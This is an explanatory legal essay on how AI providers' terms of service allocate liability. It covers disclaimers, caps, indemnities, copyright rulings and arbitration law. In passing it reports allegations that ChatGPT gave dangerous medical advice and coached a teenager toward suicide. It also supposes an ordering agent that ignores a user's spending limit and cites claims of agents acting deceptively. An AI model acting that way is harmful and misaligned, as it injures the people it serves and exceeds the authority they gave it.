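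Deleting the stored chat doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights. The reliable way to remove that effect is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the chat and retrain it without the chat. No provider could afford to do that for every deletion request. A provider could instead block certain answers, but that would hide what the model has learned without removing it.

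The risk from any one document is probably small. Models are much more likely to repeat a passage that appeared many times in their training data than one that appeared once, and Anthropic removes identifying details from the chats it keeps for training. Removing those details helps less with the closure plan, because a reader could still recognise the factory without the consultant's name.

Anthropic says that if a user turns the training setting off or deletes a chat, it will not use the data in future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained. A user who refuses in the pop-up keeps her later chats out of training, apart from the exceptions for feedback and safety. If she waits a year to refuse, it may be too late to keep out anything she wrote in between.

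Regulators face the same difficulty. Even if the Rome court had upheld the Garante's fine and information campaign, neither would have taken anyone's data out of the model.

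## What users can recover when a model harms them

When a court cannot undo a harm, it usually awards money. Most AI providers try to keep that sum very small by including four kinds of clause in their terms. Newman and Sawicki counted these clauses in the 86 contracts they studied.

| Clause | What it blocks | Contracts with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty disclaimer | Claims that the service broke a promise about quality or accuracy | 84 (97.7%) |
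| Assumption of risk | Claims that the provider was careless | 73 (84.9%) |
| Exclusion of kinds of damage | Compensation for certain losses, such as lost profits | 83 (96.5%) |
| Liability cap | Compensation above a set amount | 72 (83.7%) |

### How the clauses work

Suppose a photographer in California pays $20 a month for ChatGPT. She uploads her insurance policy and asks whether it covers flood damage to her equipment. ChatGPT wrongly answers that it does, so she doesn't buy extra coverage, and a flood destroys $50,000 worth of cameras and lights.

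She might first claim that OpenAI sold her a faulty service. But OpenAI offers its services "as is" and does not warrant that they will be accurate or free of errors, so a wrong answer breaks no promise in the contract. She may also be unable to rely on an advertisement that persuaded her to subscribe, because OpenAI's terms, like 67.4% of those in the survey, contain a *merger clause*, under which the written contract replaces any earlier promises. Newman and Sawicki report that American courts generally enforce both kinds of clause.

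She could argue instead that OpenAI was negligent, for example by releasing a model that it should have known misread insurance policies. The provider would answer with an assumption-of-risk clause. Under OpenAI's clause, any use of outputs is "at your sole risk", and Claude's terms contain similar wording. Courts used to test such clauses mainly against public policy, which gave injured people a reasonable chance. According to Newman and Sawicki, courts increasingly treat them as ordinary contract terms, which are harder to defeat. The terms of Adobe's image generator, Firefly, go further and disclaim all liability for anything that results from using the service. It is unclear whether a court would enforce that.

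The 84.9% figure probably overstates how many negligence claims would fail. Courts tend to read waivers of negligence strictly, and OpenAI's "sole risk" sentence doesn't mention negligence or fault.

If she won on either claim, the terms' exclusion of some kinds of damages could still limit what she recovered. Lawyers distinguish *direct* loss, which here is roughly the difference in value between the service she paid for and the one she got, from *consequential* loss, which follows from the failure. Her direct loss might be a few dollars of one month's subscription. The $50,000 is probably consequential loss, which OpenAI's terms exclude. American courts generally enforce such exclusions between businesses, but Newman and Sawicki describe the law on consumers' online contracts as unsettled.

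### A $50,000 loss and a $240 cap

OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose, whichever is greater. The photographer had paid $20 a month for a year, so she could recover at most $240, less than half of one percent of her loss. If she had subscribed only three months before the loss, she would have paid $60 and her limit would be $100, the same as a free user's. The other clauses could reduce her recovery to nothing.

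Of the 72 caps in the survey, 41 combine a fixed sum with the amount paid, as OpenAI's does. Adobe Firefly's cap counts only three months of payments, so a customer paying $20 a month would be limited to the fixed sum of $100. Seven contracts set only a fixed sum, from $50 at InVideo to $500 at Luminar AI.

The other 24 limit recovery to what the user paid, which for a free user is nothing. Newman and Sawicki think a cap of zero could be open to challenge, because a clause that sets damages in advance generally has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. That may be optimistic, because courts apply this rule mainly to clauses that fix the sum owed and do not usually require a cap to be an estimate of the loss.

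OpenAI's terms choose California law, which does not let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud or wilful injury, but an ordinary wrong answer is neither. Tort law also offers the photographer little help, because courts generally do not allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses. She therefore depends mostly on her contract, where OpenAI is best protected.

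### Why bodily injury is different

In 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs).

Suppose the photographer suffers the same injury after similar advice, and her hospital bills and lost earnings come to $50,000. The contract would still limit her recovery to $240, or $100 on a free account, because OpenAI's cap makes no express exception for injury. But a court would be much less likely to apply the cap, for several reasons.

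The rule against recovering purely financial losses no longer bars her claim. People have a duty not to physically injure others through carelessness, whether or not they have a contract with them. She could also argue that OpenAI's cap does not cover this claim, because the cap limits liability "under these Terms" and the duty does not arise from the Terms.

American sales law also treats physical injury differently. If a seller of consumer goods excludes consequential damages for personal injury, courts presume the exclusion is too unfair to enforce, but they don't presume this when the loss is commercial. A chatbot may not count as "goods", but a judge could apply the same principle to it.

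The largest difference comes from *strict product liability*, which requires the injured person to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Disclaimers and caps generally do not defeat such a claim when a new product injures someone. The distinction makes sense because a photographer can value and insure her cameras, but nobody can sensibly agree in advance to accept $240 for a serious lung injury.

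If the chatbot is a service instead, she will probably have to prove negligence, and the waiver becomes a bigger obstacle. American courts often enforce waivers against people injured at gyms or on ski slopes. California refuses to enforce them for some services of great public importance, and in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) its supreme court struck down a hospital's waiver. California also generally refuses to enforce waivers of gross negligence. A chatbot answering a health question resembles both a hospital and a gym in some ways, so it is hard to predict which precedents a court would follow.

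OpenAI could point to its Service Terms, which state that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. But in the same document, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the information it provides and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about patients. Although those rules apply to a separate product, they make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected medical use.

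OpenAI's liability limits apply "only to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", so the law may override them. That wording helps keep the rest of the clause enforceable where the law forbids part of it, but it leaves users to work out which part. Newman and Sawicki cite research suggesting that even unenforceable waivers can deter people from claiming, so an injured user who reads that the limit is $100 may not call a lawyer.

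### Disclaimers as warnings

A disclaimer can also help a provider as a warning, apart from its force as a contract term. A contract term removes a claim or limits how much the user can recover, if the user agreed to it and the law allows it. A warning can weaken the claim itself, because a person who knew that an answer might be wrong may have been unreasonable to rely on it.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT invented a legal complaint against him in response to a journalist's questions. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that its terms told users ChatGPT was "not fully reliable". The judge let the case go ahead in January 2024, but the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of such warnings. Walters had not used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms, but the warnings still mattered because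 they affected how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would understand the answer.

In the photographer's case, a warning beside the chat box would probably help OpenAI more than one in the terms. If she saw a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes, a court could find it unreasonable for her to risk $50,000 on one answer, even if the contract never bound her. A warning in terms she didn't open might bind her as a contract, but it is poor evidence of what she believed.

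A company's marketing can also weaken the warnings in its terms. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its claims about safety. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The harms they describe include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. If the states are right, OpenAI encouraged the same reliance that it warns users against in its terms.

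OpenAI has also used its terms as evidence of consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that the company argued in a privacy case that "all of plaintiff's claims are barred" because she had agreed to terms and a privacy policy disclosing that third parties might receive her prompts. This argument works better for privacy than for injury, because people can agree to share information, but agreeing to use a chatbot that may be wrong is hardly consent to being hurt by it.

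### The lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

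OpenAI's answer also relied on its terms. The company said that users under 18 needed a parent's permission, that the terms barred users from bypassing its safety measures, and that users accepted the service at their "sole risk".

The "sole risk" clause looks weak here as a contract term. A minor can generally cancel a contract, and Raine's parents, who are also suing for their own loss, never accepted the terms for themselves. The clause is not much better as a warning, because a notice that answers may be inaccurate warns users about factual mistakes, while the parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself.

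OpenAI's stronger argument is that Raine misused the product by breaking the rules on age and safety measures. But misuse generally excuses a manufacturer completely only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents.

A similar case against another company got further, but it did not settle how much legal force the terms have. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide less than a year after he began using the app, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. In May 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

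The judge decided only whether Garcia's claims could go ahead at an early stage, and her ruling did not depend on Character.AI's terms. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, describes the ruling more broadly, as deciding that the language model is a product and that the First Amendment does not protect its output. The judge later refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court is unlikely to review her reasoning.

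The cases against OpenAI are still pending. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Raine family had opposed coordination (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By 1 December the group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

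News reports on the coordinated cases mention no ruling on OpenAI's liability clauses. How much those clauses matter will depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which is a central dispute in the cases. If it is a product, the families can bring strict liability claims that mostly bypass the disclaimers. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, they will have to rely more on negligence, and the "sole risk" clause will be more useful to OpenAI. The contract calls everything OpenAI offers "Services", but that label is unlikely to decide the question.

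### Are low caps fair?

The risk of a general-purpose chatbot is unusually hard to price. OpenAI charges the same $20 a month whether a subscriber asks about a recipe or an insurance policy, and it cannot predict which answers people will risk money on. Suppose one subscriber in 1,000 lost $50,000 each year through wrong answers and could recover all of it. The average cost would be $50 per subscriber, more than a fifth of the annual fee. Cautious users would pay for risky ones, and free users would be even harder to cover. OpenAI might respond by refusing questions about money and health, which would hurt people who can't afford a professional.

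Insurance would solve only part of the problem. Insurers set prices using past claims, and chatbots have a short claims history. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, but a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of customers in the same week.

Courts have long accepted part of this argument in contract cases. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English court held that a carrier who delivered a mill's broken shaft late did not owe the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had not known the mill would stand idle. American courts adopted the rule. The rule fits chatbots less well, because users often explain what is at stake. The photographer uploaded her policy and might have typed in the value of her equipment. No OpenAI employee read the chat, but OpenAI's system had the kind of information the carrier lacked.

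The main objection to the caps is that providers tell users to check answers without giving them the means to do it. Pandit and colleagues point out that outputs depend partly on training data, the model's design and hidden instructions, none of which users control. Users can reword their question and hope for a better answer. The terms include no measure of quality, and the provider may change the underlying model without notice, so good answers last month are limited evidence that today's answers will be good.

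A user can easily check some answers, such as a date or a cited case. But to check a reading of an insurance policy, the photographer would have to understand the policy herself or pay someone who does, which is what she was trying to avoid by asking ChatGPT. Pandit and colleagues also note that providers market these tools as general-purpose while advertising them for particular tasks. A company that promotes a tool for a task can't easily claim that the task was unpredictable.

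Liability caps are easiest to defend for large business losses on a free or cheap plan. They are much harder to defend for physical injury, especially since the provider can test its model across many conversations and the user sees only her own. A low cap also protects careless providers, which weakens the financial incentive to test.

### When an AI agent acts for the user

Checking a model's work is harder when it acts on a user's behalf than when it answers questions. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out "dots", autonomous agents within ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's Service Terms, users are responsible for the actions dots take and the content they share on users' behalf. OpenAI also requires users to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review what the agents do, with oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

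Suppose the photographer asks a dot to buy a replacement camera for no more than $3,000, and it buys two non-refundable ones for $6,000. The terms make her responsible for transactions made on her behalf and require her to monitor her accounts and promptly raise any errors with her bank or payment provider. The bank might treat the payment as authorised because she gave the agent her card. If she sued OpenAI for the extra $3,000, the same $240 cap would apply.

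She could argue that the agent did not buy the second camera on her behalf, because it ignored the limit she had set. The clause doesn't address this directly. This gap would matter more if an agent did something worse. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' lawsuits raise concerns about agents committing computer crimes or acting deceptively against the user's intention, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The clause may help OpenAI if the user tries to recover her own losses from the company, but it cannot by itself determine what she owes to anyone the agent harms.

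Holding users responsible for the access they give an agent is reasonable, since someone who gives it an unlimited credit card and vague instructions has created much of the risk. But people use agents to avoid doing each step themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to review the agent's actions. The terms also don't specify how much review is enough, so after an expensive mistake OpenAI could nearly always argue that the user should have watched more closely. A low spending limit on the card would protect the photographer better than anything in the contract.

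## Claims by outsiders and who pays for them

The liability caps and disclaimers in AI terms bind users who accept them, but many people a model can harm have never opened an account. A contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who did not agree to it, which is partly why xAI argued that Ashley St. Clair had accepted its terms by asking Grok to remove images of her. An illustrator whose drawing reappears in a ChatGPT picture can sue regardless of OpenAI's terms.

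The terms can still determine who ends up paying her. The user and the provider can agree that one will cover the other's losses from an outsider's claim. Lawyers call this promise an *indemnity*, and either party can make it.

### One picture and three possible accounts

Suppose a garden centre in Ohio asks ChatGPT for a drawing of a fox among tulips and prints the result on its spring posters. The picture closely resembles a drawing by an illustrator nobody there has heard of. Her drawing was in the model's training data, and she had registered her copyright.

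She would probably sue the garden centre first, because it printed and displayed the picture. Not knowing about her drawing would be no defence, since American copyright law does not require knowledge or intent for infringement. Newman and Sawicki note that statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss, can reach $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement and $150,000 if it was wilful. Assume she wins $30,000.

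She could also sue OpenAI, but American law on that claim is unsettled. Since the 1990s, courts have generally held a company directly liable only if its own conduct was closely enough connected to the copying. A shop is directly liable for copies its staff make, but not for copies customers make on its photocopier. ChatGPT fits neither case well. The garden centre asked for a fox, and OpenAI chose the training data and built the system, but neither chose this particular fox.

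If the illustrator won her $30,000 from OpenAI instead, copyright law would probably not let OpenAI make the garden centre share the cost. Newman and Sawicki cite district court decisions that found no such right, which is why companies write indemnities into their contracts. So who finally pays depends on the type of account the garden centre had.

| Garden centre's account | If she wins against the garden centre | If she wins against OpenAI |
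| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ChatGPT plan | The garden centre pays | OpenAI can claim the money from the garden centre |
| ChatGPT Business | Probably the garden centre pays | OpenAI can probably claim the money from the garden centre |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or the API | OpenAI pays, unless an exclusion applies | OpenAI pays, unless an exclusion applies |

On an ordinary plan, OpenAI does not promise to cover anyone for infringing output, and it disclaims any warranty that the service is non-infringing. The garden centre could try to sue OpenAI for its loss, but the same low cap that applies to any other user would limit what it could recover. A "business or organization" must also cover, without a cap, OpenAI's losses from outsiders' claims relating to that business's use of the service, including attorneys' fees. The garden centre could therefore owe OpenAI the $30,000 and the cost of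 OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI does not require this indemnity from private individuals. A customer who put the same fox on a birthday card would owe OpenAI nothing under the clause, though the illustrator could still sue the customer. The customer would also have broken the rule against using the service in a way that infringes anyone's rights. OpenAI could in theory sue for that breach, but it would have to prove that the breach caused its loss.

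### Users as a crumple zone

Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 contracts they surveyed have a clause requiring users to indemnify the provider, though the count may include clauses that, like OpenAI's, exempt private individuals. Of these clauses, 85.3% apply when the user breaks the terms and 80% apply to use of the service generally. Only 13.3% specifically mention AI output, but a clause about use of the service would usually cover it. More than half cover claims, damages, costs and attorneys' fees.

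Only two of the 86 contracts, Adobe Firefly's and SummarizeBot's, promise to cover the user in some circumstances if an output infringes someone's copyright.

Indemnities are common and sensible in negotiated deals. A bookshop can be liable for selling a plagiarised novel, so it asks the publisher to cover that cost, and the publisher asks the same of the author. The cost ends up with the author, who knows whether the book was copied. Under the consumer terms of most AI products, the cost instead passes from the company that chose the training data to a customer who doesn't know what was in it.

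Newman and Sawicki argue that this makes users a "crumple zone", a term they borrow from Madeleine Clare Elish's work on who gets the blame when automated systems fail. In a car, the crumple zone is the part that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Outputs are partly random, so a user often cannot predict that an ordinary prompt will produce an infringing picture. The provider alone controls some of the facts that determine liability, such as how long a system keeps a copy of what the user submits. Yet 36 of the contracts require users to promise that their use will not infringe anyone's rights, and breaking that promise typically triggers the indemnity. Even if courts held providers liable for infringing outputs, users would still have to repay the providers.

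In their example, a jury orders a provider to pay $300,000 for ten infringing outputs made by one user, and the provider then claims the whole sum from that user. They accept that it may be unfair to make the provider pay when a user deliberately gets around its filters.

Providers have a commercial reason not to enforce these clauses, since they would lose any customers they bankrupted. Newman and Sawicki argue that this may not stop them, because similar considerations did not stop the American record industry from suing people who shared music online in the 2000s. One of those cases produced a $1.92 million verdict over 24 songs. The comparison is imperfect because the record companies were not suing their own subscribers.

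Their other, better reply is that if copyright claims made an AI company insolvent, a bankruptcy trustee would take over its assets, including its rights against former users. The trustee would have no customers to keep happy and might have a legal duty to collect. But the trustee would have to connect particular infringing outputs to particular users, and would sue only those worth the legal fees. A business like the garden centre is therefore a more likely target than a student.

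### The cover business customers get

OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield" in November 2023 and attracted favourable headlines, but the promise covers only some business customers. Under the OpenAI service terms of November 2026, the company covers API and Enterprise customers if an outsider claims that their use or distribution of output infringes an intellectual property right. It does not pay in these cases:

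- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
- The customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features.
- The customer modified the output or combined it with products that OpenAI did not provide.
- The customer had no right to use the input, such as another artist's drawing uploaded as a model.
- The claim concerns trade marks or related rights and arises from using the output in trade.
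- The output came from content in a third party's product.

The exclusion for modified output could remove much of the cover. The garden centre would almost certainly crop the fox image and add its name and opening hours. The clause, read literally, would then leave the garden centre without cover, even though the image infringed before anyone edited it. OpenAI's separate promise about the service itself is much fairer, because it excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from a modification. A court might read the output clause in the same way, but the wording does not require it to.

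The exclusion also conflicts with the best advice on ownership. A designer who substantially edits an AI-generated logo to gain copyright in her edits may lose OpenAI's cover for the parts she did not draw. She would have little cover against trade mark claims in any case, since businesses use logos in trade.

Small firms may not have this cover. The service terms define "Enterprise" as ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare. They name ChatGPT Business separately and do not mention it in the clause on infringing output. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement also covers customers if the service itself infringes. That would help a firm sued over how OpenAI built the model, but the agreement excludes claims arising from "Customer Content", which seems to include outputs. A company on the Business plan would be safer asking OpenAI for written confirmation than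 assuming it has the Copyright Shield. OpenAI also excludes beta features and Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from text descriptions.

The cover is valuable to customers who qualify, and few other promises in AI terms are as well protected from later changes. The May 2025 agreement exempts it from any liability cap and locks in the version in force when the contract began, so OpenAI may not materially reduce it without the customer's written consent.

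The customer has to notify OpenAI promptly, cooperate, and let it control the defence and choose the lawyers. OpenAI can settle without the customer's consent if the settlement leaves the customer with no liability, takes away none of its rights and requires no admission from it. OpenAI pays what the customer owes the outsider, including reasonable attorneys' fees, but not the customer's other losses. If a judge ordered the garden centre to take down its posters, the garden centre would have to pay for new ones.

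OpenAI's main competitors made similar promises at about the same time. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products and pay any judgment or settlement if they used its built-in filters. It soon extended the promise to customers building on OpenAI's models through its cloud, provided they adopted further safeguards. In October 2023 Google promised to cover claims over its training data and the output of certain business products, except where a customer deliberately infringed. Anthropic announced in December 2023 that it would defend commercial customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of Claude and its outputs.

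The contracts may differ more than these announcements do, so a buyer comparing them should check which products each current contract names and what terms it sets for edited output.

### Providers that blamed the user

OpenAI's terms make users responsible for content, and the company made a similar argument to a German court. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had used customised versions of ChatGPT with online search switched off, and asked questions such as what a given song's lyrics were. The chatbot reproduced much of the lyrics, with some changes.

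OpenAI argued that only users were responsible for outputs, according to the law firm CMS. The Munich regional court (LG München I) rejected this on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes in the official text of the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the companies running a model are liable for infringing outputs because they control the infringing act. That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt.

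Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* summarises the court's reasons. The lyrics had been selected as training data, the companies were responsible for the models' architecture and for their memorisation of the lyrics, and the models, rather than the prompts, produced the specific content. This division of responsibility is sensible, because someone who types a song title contributes almost nothing to the copying. It is less clear how much effort by a user would count as provoking the output. Some of GEMA's tests used custom versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described them as experts able to reproduce lyrics correctly and completely, and the court still found OpenAI liable.

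The court ordered the OpenAI companies to stop reproducing the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered them to disclose their related revenue and held that they owed GEMA damages. The judgment is not final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

In July 2026 the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs. GEMA did more to steer the results than in the OpenAI case. According to LG München I (2026), its staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and GEMA said it then picked the outputs that showed the copying most clearly.

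The court nevertheless found that Suno had infringed copyright, including through its outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). GEMA's people supplied the words in their prompts but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, which may help explain the result, since the case was about the music. The repeated attempts are a reason for caution about how often ordinary users would get such close copies, but they do not make any copy lawful.

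Neither ruling makes it safe to publish an infringing output. The law firm Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use AI systems. The German orders concern what the providers owe GEMA and do not address whether they could recover that money from a customer under an indemnity. However, a provider that lost because the court found it controlled the output would find it awkward to argue that the customer should pay for the infringement.

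### Warnings the injured person never saw

OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit, although Walters had never accepted its terms. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and ChatGPT produced a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling from the group. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

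Under Georgia law, Walters had to show that the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way, partly because ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies (quoted in MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025).

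Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. OpenAI would therefore have won even if Riehl had seen no warning.

The ruling gives providers much less protection once a user shares an output outside the chat. If Riehl had published the accusation as fact, his readers would have seen it without ChatGPT's warnings, and a court would have had to consider how they understood his article. Walters could then have sued Riehl as well. Warnings would not help the garden centre either, because copyright infringement does not depend on whether anyone believes the picture.

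A business that puts a chatbot on its own website faces a different problem, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

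Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive.

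Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, but a business's customers are usually outsiders to its contract with an AI supplier. If an airline built a similar chatbot on OpenAI's API today, it could not use that contract against a misled passenger. It would also struggle to get OpenAI to reimburse it, because OpenAI covers outsiders' claims only when they concern intellectual property and does not promise accurate answers.

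The airline's promise to OpenAI is much wider. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI, with no cap, for any outsider's claim related to the applications the customer builds. If a passenger sued OpenAI directly because the chatbot had given dangerous advice about flying with a heart condition, OpenAI could ask the airline to pay. The airline might resist if OpenAI's negligence had caused the harm, because many American courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, and the clause does not mention it. A large airline could try to negotiate a better clause, but a small travel agency would probably have to accept the standard one or buy insurance.

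## Unconscionability and forced arbitration in American courts

A customer who had no chance to negotiate a clause can still ask a court not to enforce it. In American law the usual ground is *unconscionability*, meaning that the term is unfair both in how the parties agreed to it and in what it provides. Courts consider unconscionability only after finding that a contract exists, so the judges in the Skaggs and Rose cases against Grok's maker never reached it.

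The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from a store in Washington over several years. The small print spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so she owned nothing until she had paid for all of it. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back the earlier purchases too. The federal appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce a contract if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether her contract met that test.

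Arthur Leff, in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), named the two halves of the test. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns how the agreement was made, for example through pressure or hidden terms. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns terms that are harsh or one-sided. Leff criticized the doctrine and thought the version in the Uniform Commercial Code was too vague to guide judges.

California's version matters most for AI, because 36 of the 86 contracts that Newman and Sawicki surveyed specify California law. Its courts require both kinds of unfairness but apply a *sliding scale*, which the state's supreme court set out in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000). The more there is of one kind, the less a user has to show of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it form usually counts as slightly unfair in procedure, so a user with no other procedural complaint must show that the term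 itself is very harsh. If the provider hid the term, showing that it is moderately one-sided may be enough. Courts judge fairness as of the day the parties made the contract, so a large loss later does not prove that a term was unfair.

A judge who finds a term unconscionable can drop it and enforce the rest, narrow it until it is fair, or refuse to enforce the agreement. A judge is more likely to refuse when the agreement has several unfair terms, because they suggest that the company was seeking an advantage throughout. In arbitration disputes, "the agreement" usually means only the arbitration agreement, so the rest of the contract survives.

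### Arbitration, class waivers and federal law

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The decision is binding, and a court can overturn it only on narrow grounds, which generally do not include legal errors. A *class waiver* stops users from joining a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The waiver matters most when each user has lost little. Few people would hire a lawyer over a wrongly charged $20 subscription, but a lawyer might take the case on behalf of a million subscribers.

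Newman and Sawicki found that 54.7% of the AI contracts they studied require arbitration and 51.2% waive class actions. Of the 44 contracts with a class waiver, 41 also have an arbitration clause. Both rates are lower than those in Andrea Boyack's *Abuse of Contract* (2025), which studied the online terms of 100 companies in other sectors and found arbitration clauses in 66% and class waivers in 65%. The lower rates do not necessarily mean that AI providers are more generous, because 19 of the AI contracts send disputes outside the United States, and foreign companies may have less use for American arbitration clauses.

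Unconscionability used to be a good defence against class waivers in California. In *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), the state's supreme court refused to enforce them in consumer form contracts when customers accused a company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. Vincent and Liza Concepcion relied on that rule when they sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free.

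The US Supreme Court ruled for AT&T by five votes to four in *AT&T v. Concepcion* (2011). The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts reject an arbitration agreement on grounds that apply to any contract, such as unconscionability. But the majority held that states may not use those grounds to interfere with the basic features of arbitration. It reasoned that requiring class arbitration would do so by making the process slower and more formal, and by exposing companies to enormous awards with almost no right of appeal.

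The dissenting judges replied that hardly anyone would pursue $30 alone. AT&T's contract partly met this objection by promising at least $7,500 to a customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last settlement offer. Most companies now benefit from *Concepcion* without making such a promise. According to Newman and Sawicki, courts almost always enforce a class waiver that comes with an arbitration clause.

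### How Ticketmaster lost its protection

Consumers' lawyers responded with *mass arbitration*, filing thousands of individual claims at once. The company typically owes fees on each claim. If the fees were $2,000 per claim, 5,000 claims would cost it $10 million before any hearing. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* describes how companies tried to reduce these costs, for example by requiring test cases or refusing to pay the initial fees.

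Live Nation's Ticketmaster switched to a new arbitration company, New Era ADR. New Era's stated mission, as quoted by Mondaq, was to offer a "critical prophylactic measure" against its clients' mass arbitration risk. When ticket buyers brought an antitrust class action, Ticketmaster asked the court to send their claims to arbitration at New Era. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Ticketmaster in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024).

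Under New Era's rules, a few test cases went first, and the decisions then applied to everyone else with a similar claim, including people who had no right to take part in the test cases and might not know about them. The rules also limited the evidence customers could demand and their right to appeal. The court called the rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory" (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *A Closer Look*, 2024) and refused to sever the unconscionable terms and enforce the rest. Live Nation (2025) later argued to the Supreme Court that California's approach to severance breaks federal arbitration law.

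The Ninth Circuit gave a second reason, which could matter more to other companies. It read *Concepcion* as protecting only bilateral arbitration, between one customer and one company, and held that New Era's procedure did not qualify. The old *Discover Bank* rule therefore applied and invalidated Ticketmaster's class waiver.
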